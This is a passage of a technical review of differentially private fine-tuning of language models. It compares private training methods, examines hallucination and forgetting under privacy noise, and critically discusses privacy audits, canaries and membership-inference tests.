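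Sha and colleagues tested a mixture of the two approaches to make the comparison with DP-SelFT fairer. They first trained the other methods on the same kind of synthetic texts, then fine-tuned them privately on the real data. On MNLI at ε = 5, this raised LoRA's accuracy on RoBERTa-Large from 79.8% to between 80.5% and 81.9%, depending on which commercial model wrote the texts. This gain was at least as large as the one from adding DP-SelFT's layer selection to LoRA. A simple method that trains only the attention layers had less consistent results, gaining up to 3.2 points with one text generator and losing up to 1.8 with another.

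The scores without this extra stage are identical to those in the main results. So the 300 non-private steps mentioned earlier seem to apply only to the runs with synthetic pre-tuning, and the 93.0% on SST-2 came from plain private training.

The voting scheme limits how much private information the synthetic text can contain. At ε = 0.3, the noise on each vote count has a standard deviation of at least 11 votes, and there were only 1,024 voters, so only popular candidates stand out reliably. The candidates also come from a model that never saw the private records, so a fact found only in those records can appear in the synthetic text only by coincidence.

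Zeroth-order training uses the private records at every step but doesn't calculate gradients. It picks a random direction, measures how much each example's loss changes when the weights move slightly that way, and clips each change. It then adds noise to the average and uses the result to set how far the weights move along that direction. Each step adds noise to one number instead of millions and takes much less memory. However, in a model with a million weights, a random direction captures on average only a millionth of the gradient's squared length. Unless the loss depends on only a few directions, training needs far more steps, and each step uses some of the privacy budget. The DP-SelFT and RLDP papers compare only methods that use gradients, so they don't show how well zeroth-order training performs.

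### Why the gains do not add up

These methods often remove the same loss, so their gains cannot simply be added, even though the improvements reported in these papers sum to several times the gap. On MNLI with RoBERTa-Large, layer selection alone gained 2.0 points over full private fine-tuning, LoRA alone gained 2.1, and the two together gained 2.8. On OPT-350M, LoRA cancelled the whole benefit of layer selection. Combinations may work better when the methods address different problems. Synthetic pre-tuning added up to 1.9 points on top of LoRA and layer selection, perhaps because it supplies information about the task instead of reducing noise.

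The gains are also measured against different baselines. An improvement over a badly tuned baseline includes whatever better tuning would have recovered, and a second method can't recover it again. The size of the gap also limits the combined gain. On SST-2, RoBERTa-Large reaches about 93% with plain private fine-tuning at ε = 1 and about 96% with ordinary training, so no combination of methods can be expected to gain much more than three points there. Methods with a preliminary stage, such as DP-SFT and DP-SelFT, use part of the privacy budget on that stage, which leaves less for the main training.

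In the table of paired scores, the baseline is the private method named in the comparison. The last column gives the new method's score without privacy, except for LMO-DP, where it gives the score of ordinary training. Scores are accuracy in percent, except where the test is marked as perplexity, for which lower is better. A dash means the comparison has no non-private score.

| Source | Method | Loss it targets | Test | ε | Baseline | With method | Non-private |
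|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | LoRA | Noise on many weights | MNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 5 | 77.7 (all weights) | 79.8 | – |
| | LoRA | Noise on many weights | MNLI, OPT-350M | 5 | 47.5 (all weights) | 36.1 | – |
| | Layer selection | Damage to pretrained layers | MNLI, OPT-350M | 5 | 47.5 (all weights) | 54.4 | – |
| | Layer selection with LoRA | Damage to pretrained layers | MNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 5 | 79.8 (LoRA) | 80.5 | – |
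| | Synthetic pre-tuning with LoRA | Weak signal in noisy updates | MNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 5 | 79.8 (LoRA) | 80.5–81.9 | – |
| Kunwar and colleagues | Tensor-train LoRA | Noise on many weights | Enron, GPT-2, perplexity | 5 | 26.44 (LoRA) | 24.99 | 20.14 |
| | Tensor-train LoRA | Noise on many weights | Penn Treebank, GPT-2, perplexity | 5 | 53.81 (LoRA) | 48.71 | 31.45 |
| *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* | RLDP | Fixed clipping and noise | Hospital records, GPT-2, perplexity | 0.5 | 2.138 (best of seven) | 1.487 | – |
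| | RLDP | Fixed clipping and noise | Hospital records, Mistral-7B, perplexity | 0.5 | 1.147 (best of seven) | 1.136 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | LMO-DP | Size of the noise | SST-2, RoBERTa-Large | 0.3 | 50.9 (DP-SGD) | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| | LMO-DP | Size of the noise | SST-2, RoBERTa-Large | 3 | 91.1 (DP-SGD) | 93.9 | 96.2 |

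## Rare facts, calibration and prior knowledge

Feldman's theorem predicts that private training does the most harm to facts that appear only in the private data. Benchmark averages give those facts little weight, so a private model can score well without learning what an organisation fine-tuned it to learn. In one direct test, 37.7% of a model's claims about AI topics were correct after ordinary fine-tuning on articles about them. Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave 31.6%, slightly below the 32.9% measured before any fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining seems to survive much better, although one study reports large losses of that knowledge too.

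### A test on new Wikipedia articles

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, studies hallucination, meaning claims that a model's training data does not support. The test needed facts that were absent from the model's pretraining data, so the researchers chose GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, because its pretraining data is public and contains nothing from after 2020.

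They collected 231 science articles that were added to Wikipedia after that date, though other sources may have covered the same subjects earlier. They also collected 124 articles on AI, mostly about products that did not exist before 2020, such as DeepSeek. A few cover older subjects, such as BERT and Alibaba. Several of the AI articles mention the same product, so a private model has more than one record to learn about it from.

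These 355 articles are too few for private training, so the researchers mixed them with 20,000 random Wikipedia articles that GPT-J had probably seen in pretraining. They then used LoRA to train the model to write an article from its title. The private runs used batches of 4,096 and the ordinary run used batches of 8, so the ordinary run made almost 400 times as many updates. The paper lists only one set of private settings, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

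The scores come from FactScore, an automatic method in which a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, splits each generated article into short claims and checks each against the real Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports. The last column of the table covers 250 articles from GPT-J's pretraining data that were not in the fine-tuning set.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Articles from pretraining |
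|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary, without the 355 new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 | – |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by 4.8 points on AI topics and 4.0 on science. Private fine-tuning at ε = 16 kept about a fifth of the AI gain and just over a third of the science gain. The last row is a fairer baseline than the untouched model, because fine-tuning on familiar articles alone lowered the AI score to 30.3. Both private models scored above that baseline, so they probably learned something from the new articles.

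### How solid the differences are

The paper reports that the private models scored significantly lower than the ordinary model on new articles, except at ε = 16 on AI topics. There, treating every generated article as a separate observation gave a significant difference (p = 0.009), but comparing the models topic by topic did not (p = 0.079).

The first test overstates the evidence because it treats the several articles the model wrote on each topic as if they were independent. The second compares only the worst article each model wrote on a topic, so it does not directly test the averages in the table.

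The science result also depends on which model is the judge. With Llama-3.2-3B as the judge, the gap at ε = 8 was between 2.8 and 3.5 points at every sampling temperature (the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words). With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the gap was 1.7 points at the lowest temperature, and there was no gap at the two highest.

One control experiment contradicts the main result, but the table reporting it probably contains an error, because one average is higher than its quartiles allow. When the researchers fine-tuned only on familiar articles, the private models scored 36.7 and 37.4 on AI topics, and the ordinary model scored 32.7. If these scores are correct, private models did better on AI topics when the AI articles were left out of fine-tuning than when they were included.

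### Human ratings

Five computer science graduate students rated claims that the ordinary model and the private model at ε = 16 generated about 30 AI topics. Both models had a FactScore of at least 50% on half of these topics and below 50% on the other half. Two students rated each claim.

| Share of claims | Ordinary, higher-scoring half | Private, higher-scoring half | Ordinary, lower-scoring half | Private, lower-scoring half |
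|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated as correct | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Supported by the article | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The researchers chose topics on which the two models had similar automatic scores, yet the students found far fewer supported claims in the private model's articles. FactScore may therefore understate the harm from private fine-tuning. The automatic judge also agreed less with the students on the private model's articles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with each student was 0.48 and 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.23 and 0.34 for the private one. Thirty topics are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

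### Fluent but wrong

Private models often wrote articles with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text, than the ordinary model's, even though they got more facts wrong. This shows that fluent writing is a poor sign of accuracy. Most studies of the utility gap measure perplexity on real text that the model has not seen, rather than on text it generates, so the finding does not show that their scores miss lost facts.

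Articles about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, are a good example. The ordinary model correctly described AlphaEvolve as a model but incorrectly wrote that it generates molecular structures. Both private models described it as a video game and made up details about its gameplay and developers.

The researchers also counted claims that appeared in at least two generated articles on the same topic. On AI topics, the ratio of supported to unsupported claims in this group was 0.49 for the ordinary model, 0.38 at ε = 16 and 0.34 at ε = 8. They conclude that private training systematically shifts a model towards false content.

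A simpler explanation is that the repeated errors may just be what GPT-J writes about subjects it doesn't know. The model fine-tuned without privacy and without the new articles had a ratio of 0.35, almost the same as the private model at ε = 8. The two were also close on science topics, at 0.89 and 0.88. Fine-tuning had taught GPT-J to produce an article for any title, and the private models made almost as many claims per article as the ordinary one. The researchers did not test whether training a model to express uncertainty would help.

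### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that DP makes models less certain about the next word and gives wrong words a larger share of the probability. They start from a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. Roughly, the theorem says that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − miscalibration

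The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates roughly how many true facts the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for those unseen facts, but it can't tell them from false statements, so some of its output will be false. If 20% of facts appear once, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least about 20% of the time. A model can hallucinate less by being overconfident about facts it has seen. The noise in private training also miscalibrates a model, but it can increase hallucination by moving probability to statements the model has never seen.

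One experiment used a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before. Out of 25,000 possible combinations of a person, a food and a place, 2,000 were designated as true statements. The model was trained on 200 samples and then generated 3,000 statements. Repeating some of the training facts made it hallucinate slightly less, and it hallucinated more as more noise was added to its word counts.

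GPT-J's predictions also became flatter after private fine-tuning, meaning that it took more words to cover 90% of the probability, especially at ε = 8. The predictions flattened on both new and familiar articles, but factual scores fell only on the new ones, so flattening alone doesn't explain the errors. The researchers point to changes in how the model ranks words. The private and ordinary models' sets of likely words overlapped less on new text (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on familiar text (0.71).

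That comparison is flawed because the ordinary model had trained on the new articles, so it would predict them more confidently than any model that had learned less from them. The private model's flatter predictions could be a sign that it failed to learn the facts, rather than the cause of its errors. Sampling at a lower temperature, which sharpens the predictions, did not remove the gap when Llama-3.2-3B was the judge.

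ANADP, a 2024 method that moves noise away from the most important weights, scored 33.5 on AI topics at ε = 16 and 32.0 at ε = 8, about the same as DP-SGD. Its privacy proof also appears incomplete, because the method uses the private gradients to decide where to add less noise.

### How often a fact must appear

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues measured how many times GPT-2 must see a fact to learn it under DP. They invented 30 facts about fictional places, such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath", and repeated each one between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data. Training lasted 15 passes. A group of facts counted as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least one half.

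| Noise multiplier | ε | Repetitions per pass needed by pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 13 | Not learned at 60 |
| 1.0 | 6 | Not learned at 60 |

At ε = 13 and below, the model failed to learn even facts it saw 900 times over the run. GPT-2 without pretraining needed 30 repetitions at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at stricter budgets.

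This failure comes from the noise that DP-SGD needed in a very small experiment. The definition of DP does not require the failure, because at ε = 13 DP's limit on learning a fact that appears in 60 records is far too loose to matter.

Each pass contained only 580 sentences, in batches of 64, and the noise-batch ratio was about 0.011 at ε = 13. In the earlier table of batch sizes, a dataset of 100,000 records allows a ratio of about 0.0012 even at ε = 1. A larger dataset would therefore need less noise relative to the batch size, but a fact that appears 60 times would also make up a smaller share of the data. The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other datasets.

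### VaultGemma's factual accuracy

The same paper used FactScore to test VaultGemma, which Google trained privately from the start at ε = 2. The Gemma models' pretraining data probably included all the test articles, but GPT-2's did not, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained without Wikipedia.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
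| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored significantly lower than the ordinary Gemma models, although none of them matches it in both size and training data. On AI topics, it scored much closer to Gemma 3 than to GPT-2, but on science it did no better than GPT-2, which was not trained on the articles. Repetition in the pretraining data may explain the difference, since many web pages discuss ChatGPT but few discuss obscure subjects such as the cancer exodus hypothesis. The paper includes no count of how often each topic appeared in that data, so this is a guess.

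### Does private fine-tuning erase earlier knowledge?

Private fine-tuning changed factual accuracy by no more than a point on articles from GPT-J's pretraining data. Das and colleagues report a very different result for Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on customer-service conversations and then tested on SciQ (science questions), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and HellaSwag. The table shows roughly how many percentage points its accuracy fell.

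| Fine-tuning method | SciQ | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, DP-SGD | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| All weights, ordinary | 75 | 9 | 30 |
| LoRA, ordinary | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A fall of 75 points leaves at most 25% accuracy on SciQ, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. But ordinary training of all the weights lowered accuracy as much as DP-SGD did, so these results don't show that privacy was responsible. Both runs made 50 passes through a narrow set of conversations. The models may also have kept some of the knowledge but lost the ability to answer in the expected way.

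Noise could still have caused the damage in the private run. The noise multiplier was only 0.1, which normally gives very weak privacy. But the batches held four examples and the noise covered all two billion weights, so the noise vector was more than a thousand times the maximum length of the summed clipped gradients. The ordinary run had no noise but used a learning rate five times higher, so the two runs may have lost the same amount for different reasons. Das and colleagues did not test private LoRA on these benchmarks.

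In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on each of six datasets at ε = 8, then measured its loss on the other five. Private training on SAMSum, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, lowered the loss on SAMSum from 2.75 to 2.46 and raised the loss on the other datasets by less than 0.01. Training only the last layer raised the loss on the other datasets by up to 0.06, and prefix-tuning raised it by up to 0.55. An untrained prefix also raised the loss considerably, so prefix-tuning's side effects may have little to do with privacy.

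On most of the other datasets, private fine-tuning barely changed the loss even on the training data. A model that has hardly changed has little chance to forget anything, so SAMSum is the only informative case. Loss on general text is also a weak measure of factual knowledge.

The table compares the three studies.

| | Das and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
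| Model | Gemma-2B | GPT-J 6B | Pythia-1B |
| Trained weights | All | LoRA | All, last layer, LoRA or prefix |
| Privacy | Noise multiplier 0.1, no stated ε | ε = 8 and 16 | ε = 8 |
| Batch size | 4 | 4,096 | 4 to 64 |
| Passes through the data | 50 | 20 | 1 to 32 |
| Ordinary run for comparison | Yes | Yes | Not on the other datasets |
| Test of earlier knowledge | Multiple-choice questions | Claims in generated articles | Loss on other text |
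| Result | Falls of 10 to 70 points | Within 1 point of the start | Loss almost unchanged, except with last-layer and prefix-tuning |

The evidence suggests that private fine-tuning doesn't erase earlier knowledge when it uses LoRA or a moderate amount of training. GPT-J's private version stayed closer to its starting weights than the ordinary one, which probably helped. The GPT-J test was easy, though, because most of the fine-tuning data was familiar Wikipedia text, much like the test articles. Training all the weights for a long time on narrow data can do serious damage, and DP-SGD doesn't prevent it. A private run with large batches, tested on the same benchmarks as Gemma, would show whether noise adds to that damage. All these models are much smaller than those in wide use in December 2026.

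### Smaller groups and rarer classes

Averages can also hide unequal losses between groups. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups and classes than for common ones. Clipping can contribute by removing the extra influence of unusual examples, and a small group also has a weaker signal relative to the noise because it has fewer examples.

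A small average loss can therefore hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose a hospital's model loses 1 point of accuracy for 95% of its patients and 20 points for the other 5%. Its average accuracy falls by only about 2 points.

Ramesh and colleagues cite four studies from 2020 to 2024 as evidence that privacy also makes language models' results less fair. Their own experiment had no data on groups of people, but they found a similar pattern across topics. At ε = 8, private training lowered scores by 6.1 points on AI articles, which mostly covered subjects new to GPT-J, and by 2.6 points on science articles, which were more likely to cover familiar subjects.

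Paired tests of private and ordinary fine-tuning usually report one average per dataset, so they can't show whether the utility gap is wider for particular groups. In 2024, Xinyu Zhou and Raef Bassily published a private training method that aims to reduce the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error.

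## Attacks, audits and privacy accounting

Much of the utility gap comes from the noise in DP-SGD. Developers choose how much noise to add using privacy accounting, which gives an upper bound on what the model could leak. If real models leak much less than the bound, better analysis alone could let developers use less noise and recover part of the gap. Measured leakage in finished models is far below the bound, with an ε of about 2 for one language model fine-tuned at ε = 8. But stronger tests have repeatedly raised these measurements, and two common practices make the stated ε lower than the true one.

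### How an audit works

A privacy audit estimates leakage by experiment.

1. Write a set of test records, known as canaries, and add a random half of them to the training data.
2. Train the model and score every canary, for example by how much training raised the probability that the model gives it.
3. Guess that the high-scoring canaries were in the data. Count the share of included canaries that this catches (the true-positive rate) and the share of left-out canaries that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate).
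4. Convert the two rates into an ε. Under (ε, δ)-DP, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ.

A test that catches 30% of the included canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the excluded ones implies an ε of at least ln 30, or about 3.4, before allowing for chance. The audit gives a lower bound and accounting gives an upper bound, so the true leakage lies between them. A low audit result can mean that the model leaks little or that the test was weak.

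Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reported in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that earlier audits came close to the theoretical ε only under implausible conditions, such as a dataset built entirely to expose one record, and needed thousands or millions of training runs. Their improved audits nearly matched the theoretical ε on ordinary data, provided that the observer saw every update. They also found bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, then reduced the number of runs to one by independently including or leaving out many canaries.

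Standard accounting therefore does not overstate the privacy loss against an observer who sees all of training. Any overstatement must arise because most real observers see only the finished model.

### What the final model reveals

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate the leakage of the final model by treating the loss as linear. Each record then has the same gradient throughout training, and the final weights contain the sum of all the updates. If the clipping norm is 1, a record adds 1 to this sum along its gradient each time a batch includes it. Over T steps with sampling rate q, the record adds about qT in total, while the noise in the same direction builds up to a standard deviation of σ√T.

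In a run of 1,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1% and a noise multiplier of 0.5, one record adds about 10 to the sum, and the noise has a standard deviation of 15.8, so the record shifts the final weights by 0.63 standard deviations. Someone who sees every update can detect the record much more easily, because it shifts about ten of the updates by two standard deviations each. By a standard approximation, these are together equivalent to a single shift of about 2.3 standard deviations. With a noise multiplier of 1, the shifts are much closer, at 0.32 for the final weights and 0.41 for the full set of updates. Hiding the updates should therefore help most when the noise multiplier is small, as it usually is with small batches.

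Steinke and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2, which they fine-tuned with differential privacy on Persona-Chat. Their canaries were tokens that never occur in that dataset.

| Batch size | Standard ε | Final-model estimate | Audited ε | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

Under standard accounting, the run with the smallest batches is far less private than the run with the largest, but the final-model estimate, the audit result and perplexity are almost the same for both. Results for an image classifier were similar, with audited values of 1.6 to 1.8 while the standard ε ranged from 8 to 14.

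If the estimate is right, the main benefit is that training would need less compute, since small batches would leak less private information than the accounting suggests. A team that already uses large batches would recover less utility. If tighter accounting lowered ε from 8 to 6, the team could use about a fifth less noise and still report ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, by the formula for Gaussian noise. If the true ε were the audited value of 2, the noise could fall to about a third of its original level. For comparison, loosening ε from 1 to 6.7 raised RoBERTa-Large's accuracy by only one to two points on MNLI, SST-2 and QQP.

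The estimate is not a guarantee, and Steinke and colleagues constructed cases where it is too low. In one, a quadratic penalty on the weights raised the true ε to 2.27, slightly above the estimate of 2.22. In a more extreme case, they chose the model and the other training records so that the final weights stored a trace of every step, and an audit of those weights alone matched the full standard bound. Such a model would never arise by accident, but its existence rules out a proof that hiding the updates always helps. A theorem that gives a tighter bound therefore has to assume something about the loss. Existing ones mostly assume that it is convex or smooth, which nobody has shown for language models.

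### Better canaries find more leakage

The audited values near 2 depend on how easily the canaries can be detected. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited finished image classifiers trained at ε = 10 on 1,000 records and measured ε values of 7.21 and 6.95. They chose starting weights that made leakage as visible as possible. This is a fair test of the accounting, which holds for any starting weights, but a hospital fine-tuning a public model would not start from such weights.

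Audit results also depend on the design of the canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used optimisation to design canary images and obtained lower bounds several times higher than those from earlier audits, though less consistently at ε = 1. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025) describes its results as the first non-trivial audits of large language models, so methods for text are newer and probably have more room to improve.

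In the most recent of these studies, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated the canaries by prompting a language model for office emails at a high temperature, which gives text that is unusual but still resembles real email. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with LoRA on the Enron emails, including each canary once and using a noise multiplier of only 1/256. An ordinary privacy budget would need roughly a hundred times as much noise.

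Mitchell and colleagues measure leakage with μ. If a model has leakage μ, telling whether it was trained on a given record is as hard as telling which of two normal distributions, with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart, a single draw came from. At a μ of 1.35, a test can catch 75% of included records while wrongly flagging 25% of the others, and they consider any higher value worrying. The formal bound for their run was about 13,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Under the more realistic assumption that each record took part in five steps, the bound was still 572.

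Measured leakage was far lower. After 2,700 steps, the model matched the held-out loss of ordinary fine-tuning. The model-written canaries exceeded 1.35, but the random tokens, real emails held back from training and invented personal details all stayed below it. A tiny amount of noise therefore removed most of the measurable leakage without reducing utility, although the run needed more than twice as many steps as one with clipping alone.

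This is the best evidence that DP-SGD adds more noise than typical records need. It also shows the risk of relying on audits, because a team using only the older canaries would have judged this noise level safe. Better canaries could likewise reveal leakage in a model that passes today's audits.

### LoRA without noise

If a little noise is enough for most records, some may need none. Das and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with DP-SGD at a noise multiplier of 0.1 on four models with one to seven billion weights. They measured how well each model predicted the names and numbers in its training conversations. They also planted ten copies of a sentence containing an ID number and checked how highly the model ranked that number among the alternatives.

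LoRA without noise leaked about as little as DP-SGD on these measures for most of the training run. It also predicted ordinary words better and needed about half the computation. The advantage shrank with longer training, especially in the larger models.

Das and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this, but it doesn't establish privacy. It correctly shows that restricting an update to fewer directions can't make it longer, but a short update can still identify a record if nothing hides it. Their comparison with DP-SGD also assumes that dividing the record's influence by the clipping norm times the noise multiplier makes it smaller. With their own settings that product is 0.001, so the division makes the influence a thousand times larger.

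Other experiments found much more leakage from LoRA. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* planted about 90 copies of a sentence containing a secret code in the training data of GPT-2 models, making up 0.25% of the examples. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the code had the highest possible memorisation score. Private training lowered the score sharply, even at ε = 50.

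The disagreement probably comes from what each study planted and how often. Mitchell and colleagues found that a low LoRA rank mainly limits memorisation of text unlike the model's own writing. At rank 4, Gemma 3 1B memorised plausible emails more easily than strange ones, and at higher ranks it memorised stranger text as well. LoRA happens to protect records such as a random ID number repeated ten times. It gives no bound for other records, so it is a useful default for teams that won't use DP, but a poor substitute when a guarantee is needed.

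### Membership inference on Pythia 1B

The strongest evidence against cutting the noise comes from Marek and colleagues, who tested whether an observer could tell which records Pythia 1B had been fine-tuned on. They report AUC, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, which is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. AUC averages over all records, so it can be low even when a few records are easy to identify.

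The stronger test compares the model with a second model fine-tuned in the same way on other records from the same source. The weaker test only adjusts the model's loss on each text using a reference model's loss. The table shows averages over four fine-tuning methods.

| Fine-tuning data | Test | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the pretraining text | Stronger | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
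| | Weaker | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Like the pretraining text | Stronger | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| | Weaker | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

By the weaker test, ε = 8 gives more than enough protection on unfamiliar data, and a team could reasonably ask for less noise. The stronger test leads to the opposite conclusion. The two tests also gave different results for LoRA without differential privacy, with an AUC on the SAMSum conversations of 0.51 under the weaker test and 0.86 under the stronger one.

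Familiar data leaked slightly more than unfamiliar data at the same ε, and text from the pretraining set leaked no more than new text from the same sources. Familiar records are therefore no safer, even though familiarity improves a private model's utility.

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a real risk and recommend budgets below 0.1. However, their figures at ε = 0.1 are hard to reconcile with the mathematical limit on such tests. With a negligible δ, no test against an ε-private model can exceed an AUC of e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1. At that budget, the stronger test averaged 0.61 and 0.64, and it reached 0.75 for full fine-tuning on familiar data.

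Some of the excess could come from reporting the best AUC found in a search over the test's settings. Any remaining excess means that either the true ε was higher than the stated one, or the test was picking up differences between the two sets of texts unrelated to training. In the second case, the scores at ε = 8 are inflated too. The AUC for full fine-tuning on familiar data was 0.80 at ε = 8, only 0.05 higher than at ε = 0.1.

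The ceiling at ε = 8 is much higher, at about 0.87 for a run that leaks as much as the image classifier analysed by Gomez and colleagues. An average of 0.73 or 0.78 is close enough to suggest that the noise isn't mostly wasted against a well-informed observer. But much depends on how well informed the observer is. When Marek and colleagues replaced the matching second model with other publicly available ones, the test's performance fell close to guessing at ε = 8, particularly on unfamiliar data.

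### Models with the same ε can memorise very different amounts

Comparisons of private methods treat two models with the same ε as equally private. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails, and Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on invented author profiles. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise so that every run in a group had the same ε. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's gain in utility.

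The surviving models differed widely in what they memorised. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama-2-7B could name the genre of more than 80% of the invented authors, while others could do so for hardly any. The spread increased with model size, dataset size and ε.

The highest scores are consistent with the guarantee. The dataset in that experiment included several paraphrases of each profile, and a per-example ε gives weaker protection to a fact that appears in more than one record, such as a phone number at the bottom of hundreds of emails.

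Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased memorisation. Doubling the learning rate added two to four times as much memorisation as doubling the batch size. For the same amount of computation, using larger batches and fewer steps reduced memorisation. Training for longer at a lower learning rate also reduced it.

Much of the progress in private training since 2021 has come from better settings, including high learning rates, at an unchanged ε. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that some of that gain came from letting the model memorise more, within the limit that ε sets. The utility gap at ε = 8 has therefore narrowed, but the actual protection may have weakened too.

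An audit might not have caught this. Hu and colleagues audited their models with the method from *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* and found almost no relation between the audited ε and memorisation (a rank correlation of −0.13). They leave open whether the audit was too weak or the two are unrelated. Either way, ε alone isn't enough to certify a model, because a regulator that approved one model at ε = 8 could not assume that another at ε = 4 would memorise less.

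### Shuffled data

Accounting normally assumes Poisson sampling, the independent random draws in step 1 of DP-SGD. Most training software instead shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches, which is faster and simpler. Hu and colleagues, like many others, trained on shuffled data but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling.

Poisson sampling and shuffling differ in how certain an observer can be that a record took part in training. Over one pass of 100 steps at a sampling rate of 1%, Poisson sampling has a 37% chance of never using a given record, whereas shuffling uses every record exactly once. With almost no noise, someone who saw every update could detect every shuffled record but at most 63% of the Poisson-sampled ones.

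In 2024, Lynn Chua and colleagues showed that the true ε with shuffling can be substantially higher than the Poisson calculation gives. The error probably matters most in runs that combine small batches with little noise, and least in runs with a large noise multiplier. A team that shuffles would need to add more noise to keep the promised ε, which would widen its utility gap.

Teams can instead sample as the accounting assumes. Poisson batches vary in size, which is awkward for hardware that needs fixed shapes, so Mitchell and colleagues truncated them. They set the average batch to 880 records and the maximum to 1,024, which a random batch would exceed only about once in a million steps. The mismatch is therefore a fault in how teams train and report their models, and correcting it needn't reduce utility much.

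### Tuning outside the budget

The second omission is harder to fix. Hu and colleagues tried 15 to 60 configurations for each combination of model and data and, following common practice, did not count the privacy leakage from those trials in ε.

In the worst case, a team that trained 60 models at ε = 1 and published all of them would have a combined ε of roughly 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Publishing only the best one reveals much less. In 2022, Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke proved that selecting the best model adds only modest leakage under certain conditions, such as drawing the number of trials at random, as long as every trial is private. This guarantee does not cover tuning with non-private runs and then training once with DP.

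Counting the tuning trials in the privacy budget would widen most published gaps, because ordinary fine-tuning has no such budget to limit the number of settings tried. The effect on accuracy may be small where data is plentiful, as the RoBERTa-Large scores suggest. It is likely to be larger for a hospital with a thousand notes, which would have to either add more noise to allow a proper search or accept default settings that may not suit its data.
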